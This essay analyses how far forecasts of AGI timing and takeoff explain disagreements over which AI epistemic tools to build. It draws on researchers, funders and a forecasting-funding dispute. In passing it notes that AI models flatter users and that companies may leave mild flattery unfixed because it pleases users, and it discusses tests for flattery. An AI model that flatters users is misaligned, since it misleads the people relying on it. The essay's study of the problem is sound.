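Wiblin considers the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Clean tasks, such as programming, have results that a computer can check. In July, AI managers were still struggling to run a real café and shop, which involved staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Builders would learn more from progress on messy work than from another record in programming, because research strategy and policy advice are messy too. If AI became good at those two, takeoff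 would probably be closer, and AI could also build better epistemic tools with less human help.

A team can decide in advance what it will do about such signs. Suppose the ten people review their plan every six months. If an AI company showed that its models could choose, run and interpret research projects for months without people, the team might pause work on the knowledge commons and move everyone who could help to the forecasting service and the tests. If that hadn't happened by the end of 2028, the team could move two or three people from the service to the reliability record. A binding limit on AI development that looked likely to last would be a reason to make that move sooner. But at least one person should collect and grade statements from the start, because the record will need those years of grades if AI comes late.

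## How much of the disagreement comes from forecasts

A plan to move staff whenever the signs change makes sense only if priorities depend on forecasts. One way to check this for a particular disagreement is to suppose that both sides accept the same arrival date and takeoff speed. If they would then choose the same tool, their different forecasts were causing the disagreement. Otherwise, better forecasts won't resolve it.

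This same-forecast test is a thought experiment. People rarely publish what they would do if someone else's forecast were right, so the test relies on guessing their answers from the reasons they give for their own choices. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt come closest to stating how a forecast should affect the choice. In their 2025 paper for Forethought, they say the best way to speed up an application depends on the "target timeline", the most likely bottlenecks and the means available.

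### Lasting projects and well-timed boosts

Finnveden's August 2024 essay for Forethought seems to give the opposite advice to the paper Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt published seven months later. Finnveden wants projects that last, while Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept improvements that the next generation of models will make obsolete, as long as those improvements arrive at a crucial moment. Neither side attaches a date to its advice.

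Most of this disagreement disappears once the two sides share a date. If they all expected a critical period from mid-2027 to mid-2028, better prompts and supporting software for the models of early 2027 could help during at least part of it, and it would hardly matter that nobody would need them by 2029. If they all expected it in 2036 instead, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's condition would fail, because software written around a 2027 model would be long out of date. The two would then probably join Finnveden in preferring something like a general dataset.

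The remaining disagreement is over whether to build tools that companies already have strong reasons to build. Finnveden would leave these to the companies. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, in the appendices to their Forethought paper, don't rule out a tool because of such competition, since the market can be slow to respond. How quickly companies copy a good idea is a question about business rather than AI timelines, but the answer matters more if the critical period is close.

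Even this difference may be small. Finnveden sees some value in short-lived improvements, and he and Cotton-Barratt were writing together by April 2026.

### One forecast, two kinds of tool

In his talk for Elicit, Stuhlmüller divides the field into projects that "raise the floor", by making everyone better at reasoning, and projects that "raise the ceiling", by going beyond what any human can now understand. The first group includes context notes and tests of AI models. The second includes scenario modelling and Decision Mate, a project in which an AI system talks to every member of a group in parallel, passes relevant information between them and helps them reach a decision they are all happy with.

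Stuhlmüller backs both groups on a single forecast, so the forecast can't be what separates them. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because he was listing promising projects in a talk and didn't have to choose between them, and he didn't say how he would divide a budget.

His examples show more clearly where a forecast does matter. A test for flattery and context notes on every website would both raise the floor, but the test could be ready within months, while the notes would take years to spread. Among the ceiling projects, a tool that lists possible outcomes already existed in draft, but his ultimate goal is something like AlphaZero for scenario planning, which would search a huge tree of events and responses. Someone who expected superintelligence soon would take the quick projects from both groups, but to choose between the groups they would need a view about whose reasoning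 matters.

Stuhlmüller also asked people who doubted his timeline to take the problem seriously anyway. He invited his audience to question whether these tools belong together and whether they would arrive on their own as AI improved, and changing the timeline wouldn't settle either question.

### Dates and leverage

It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement between Ord and Greenblatt comes from their forecasts, because they also disagree about how much extra weight an early arrival deserves. Ord gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. Greenblatt gives 50% over the same period, but for the full automation of AI research. Neither has put a number on the extra weight, so the multipliers below are invented. The table shows how much of a planner's attention an arrival within five years would get.

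| Chance of arrival within five years | Early work matters 1.5 times as much | Early work matters 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 43% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% |

If Ord's position is the top left cell and Greenblatt's is the bottom right, they are 48 percentage points apart. Switching only the dates to Greenblatt's would raise Ord's figure from 27% to 60%, while switching only the multiplier would raise it to 43%. Dates therefore explain about two-thirds of the gap.

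Different dates explain less of the disagreement if Ord and Greenblatt are partly forecasting different things. Ord's threshold includes doubling the pace of science, and AI that does all AI research might need another year or two to do that. If Greenblatt gave a one-in-three chance of reaching Ord's threshold within five years, dates and leverage would each explain about half of the disagreement.

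Ord told Wiblin in July that work on short timelines has special advantages, but he rejected advising everyone to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. People also disagree about what others are already doing. Ord suspects that AI safety specialists may be betting too heavily on short timelines, while one reader of his essay thinks they hedge badly against them by doing too little work on slowing AI down. Counting who is working on what would help settle this more than another forecast would.

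### A funding dispute with few dates in it

In 2026 a public argument broke out over whether forecasting deserves charitable money. Marcus Abramovitch, formerly the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, started it with *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and he sees no decisions that it has demonstrably improved. For comparison, he points to hundreds of millions of hens freed from cages and about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity.

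Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US security officials, though he can't share most of the details. The one example he describes is a tournament in which forecasters predicted that AI would soon max out most existing benchmarks. He says this partly inspired a call for better benchmarks from the funder Coefficient Giving. He considers think tanks a fairer comparison than malaria charities, since the benefits of research are diffuse and hard to measure.

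If Abramovitch and Rosenberg agreed on timelines, Abramovitch would still see too few results and Rosenberg would still have evidence he couldn't publish. Rosenberg's reply brings up timelines in only one place, where he says he thinks the next few years are especially important for forecasting, partly because some thoughtful researchers expect "superhuman coders" by 2029. A longer timeline would weaken that argument but not the rest of his case.

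Abramovitch was writing mainly about platforms and tournaments for human forecasters, so he might judge AI forecasters differently. But his main question, whether forecasts help anyone make better decisions, applies to AI forecasters too.

### What a shared forecast would settle

The table sorts the disagreements by how much an agreed arrival date and takeoff speed would help. The ratings are judgements.

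| What people disagree about | Effect of agreeing on a forecast |
|---|---|
| Whether a tool with a known completion date will be ready in time | Settles it |
| Whether to build software around today's models | Mostly settles it |
| How long users will take to adopt a tool | Narrows the disagreement |
| How long a tool will stay better than the alternatives | Narrows the disagreement |
| Whose decisions matter most | Small, though a fast takeoff leaves voters little time |
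| Whether companies will build the tool anyway | Very small |
| How easily someone could misuse it | Very small |
| Whether anyone can check its output | Very small |
| What the builder is good at | None |

Ord gave Wiblin an example of a choice that depends on AI timelines. If transformative AI is two years away, he sees no point in trying to build a European alternative to American AI, but if it is ten years away, he thinks this could be the most important project of all.

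The kind of takeoff can matter as much as its date. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes a "silent" intelligence explosion, in which AGI arrives while the main decision-making institutions are still much as they are today. In that case, it seems especially important to prepare to automate safety research, while preparation for many other changes can wait until superintelligent AI can help. A builder who expected a silent explosion would therefore probably build tools for AI companies before tools for the public.

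Agreeing on a forecast of AI progress narrows disagreements about adoption but doesn't settle them. Suppose two builders agree that the critical period starts in early 2029 and that a forecasting service will be finished at the end of 2027. One thinks a ministry would take a year to adopt it, and the other thinks it would take four. Only the first has a reason to build it for that ministry. A faster takeoff might make officials adopt tools sooner because they are worried, or later because they are too busy, so agreeing on takeoff speed may not bring the builders much closer on adoption times.

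The argument over what companies will build anyway is mostly about incentives, and it would be much the same whether advanced AI arrived in 2028 or 2040. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting and reasoning tools, the staff expect AI companies to fix glaring faults such as invented court cases, but are less hopeful about mild flattery because it often pleases users. Abramovitch thinks the market would have paid for forecasting platforms by itself, and notes that the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars. Rosenberg answers that prediction markets discourage people from sharing their reasoning and have no good way to forecast a policy's effects, which is often what decision-makers need most.

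Concerns about misuse depend a little more on timelines. Coefficient's staff considered whether their grants might speed up AI in general, and concluded that the net effect was more likely to be good, partly because the sums were modest. Someone who thought better benchmarks mainly helped AI companies would object to such grants on almost any timeline. In their Forethought article, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden warn that people who rely on AI tools may gradually lose their ability to reason critically. This concern grows the longer people use the tools before transformative AI arrives.

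People also disagree about whether to trust a tool's output when nobody can check it. In a 2023 result, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction. One commenter on Rosenberg's reply called that figure "ludicrous" and thought that advice from Rosenberg's institute had plausibly made AI companies' policies worse. Agreeing on when AI will arrive wouldn't reassure someone who thinks the forecasters are badly wrong about what it will do.

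### Did priorities move when forecasts did?

Changes in forecasts over time could provide better evidence than a thought experiment. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord noted that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later since 2023 and Erdil's had moved earlier. Kokotajlo's then moved earlier again. If people choose epistemic tools based on forecasts, some builders and funders should have changed which tools they built or funded during this period and cited changing forecasts as the reason.

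Such a change is easy to misread. In January 2024, Finnveden's two favourite projects were an organisation that would use AI to investigate important questions and legislation against harmful AI persuasion. His August essay was mostly about technical work, such as generating forecasting questions. But he explained that this emphasis was an accident of how the essay came to be written, and that he didn't think the other kind of work was less important.

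His 2026 article with Cotton-Barratt does recommend new priorities, and it gives the automation of research as the reason, which is partly a forecast. He and Cotton-Barratt say they hadn't previously analysed what rapid AI progress would mean for their own field and wanted to correct that. They had also seen models become good enough for many useful tools, which is an observation about the present. So their priorities changed when they thought through a forecast, and they give no sign that they had come to expect automation sooner.

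Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had already tied their advice to AI progress rather than to dates. In 2025 they wanted perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk to focus on speeding up useful AI applications. They thought more than half could reasonably do so by the time those applications were "a big deal". Someone following this advice would change jobs in response to what AI could do, even if their forecast stayed the same.

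Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made the clearest change by a funder. Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that forecasting had become an official focus area. The funder later offered $8–10 million for AI forecasting and reasoning tools, with applications due by 6 February 2026. It gave time pressure as one reason for its interest, and thought AI might match the best human forecasters before 2030.

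On 25 February, less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, though Coefficient still makes key forecasting grants through other programmes, including Navigating Transformative AI.

Neither notice gives a reason. Shorter timelines may have led the funder to keep only the grants most relevant to AI. It might also have been disappointed with the results, as Abramovitch was, or have expected companies to build AI forecasters without its help. It could simply have been reorganising. There is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

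One forecaster did connect timelines to grants in a comment on the programme's 2024 announcement. Their median forecast for superintelligence was in the late 2030s, and they said this was part of the reason they were most excited about forecasting projects closely related to AI, listing AI products for forecasting and epistemics first. They were explaining a preference they already had, so the comment doesn't show whether a different forecast would have changed it.

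The most explicit case of a change is Ozzie Gooen's departure from the field. He founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) in 2019 to build software for researchers, including a programming language for making estimates under uncertainty. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), he announces that he is leaving for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind. He says he has recently become "more concerned about short timelines", but also that he felt constrained by how little computing power he could afford and had received an offer that seemed more valuable than carrying on.

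In replies to readers, Gooen adds that raising money had been hard and that two funders interested in this kind of work had both stopped fairly quickly. He also wasn't sure that his software was still valuable enough for a large company now that language models had become much more powerful. He might have left for these reasons even if his timelines had stayed the same. His decision is also weak evidence about which epistemic tool should come first, because he stopped building them.

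After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought there wasn't time for another. He now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument, because a book would probably still arrive in time. His forecast didn't clearly change in between. This example concerns a book rather than an epistemic AI tool, but it shows that two people, or one person at different times, can draw opposite conclusions from similar forecasts.

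None of these cases shows someone switching epistemic tools because their forecast changed. METR's November report might still lead someone to do so, but it is only a month old, and few organisations replan that fast.

### Forecasts that suit the work

The work people want to do could also influence their forecasts. People who want to build a public institution over ten years have a reason to hope for long timelines, and people who want to advise AI companies may enjoy believing that the next two years are decisive. Even honest people may examine unwelcome forecasts more closely, or spend their time with colleagues who share the forecast they prefer.

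Abramovitch similarly told Rosenberg that it is hard to convince people of something when their work relies on their not believing it. He was talking about whether forecasting is useful, so the remark doesn't show that anyone has distorted a timeline. Ord thinks government ministers are likely to pick whichever credible date suits them, but that is a prediction about ministers, so it doesn't show this either.

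In line with this worry, Rosenberg was surprised by how few experts in the AI industry and AI policy predict the kind of transformation that AI company leaders and the safety community commonly discuss. So forecasts differ between professional groups. This could be because people's work shapes their forecasts, because people choose work that fits their forecasts, or because one group knows more. Rosenberg also says that timeline forecasts have had major effects on people's careers, and gives the example of 80,000 Hours, which bases some of its career advice on them. That supports the second explanation for career choices, but doesn't show whether forecasts affect which tools people build once they have joined the field.

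Individual histories give mixed evidence on whether people's forecasts follow their interests. Ord helped found an organisation in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members, and he considers *The Precipice* one of the best things he has done. A broad forecast leaves room for more projects like these. But he once believed there was no time for a second book, which was an inconvenient belief for an author. Kokotajlo lengthened his timelines after he had become known for short ones, which would be odd if he were only protecting his reputation.

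The people involved also influence one another. Finnveden gave substantial input to Coefficient's request for proposals, which thanks Cotton-Barratt, Gooen, Greenblatt and Lifland for discussions and suggestions. If these people came to share both a forecast and a priority, it would be hard to tell which spread first, or whether they picked up both from the same conversations.

A small survey could show much more. Someone could ask thirty builders for their forecast, how long they expect adoption to take, and which tool they think should come first. The builders would then choose again, first assuming Ord's dates and then assuming Kokotajlo's. Repeating the survey each year would show whether their forecasts changed before or after their work did.
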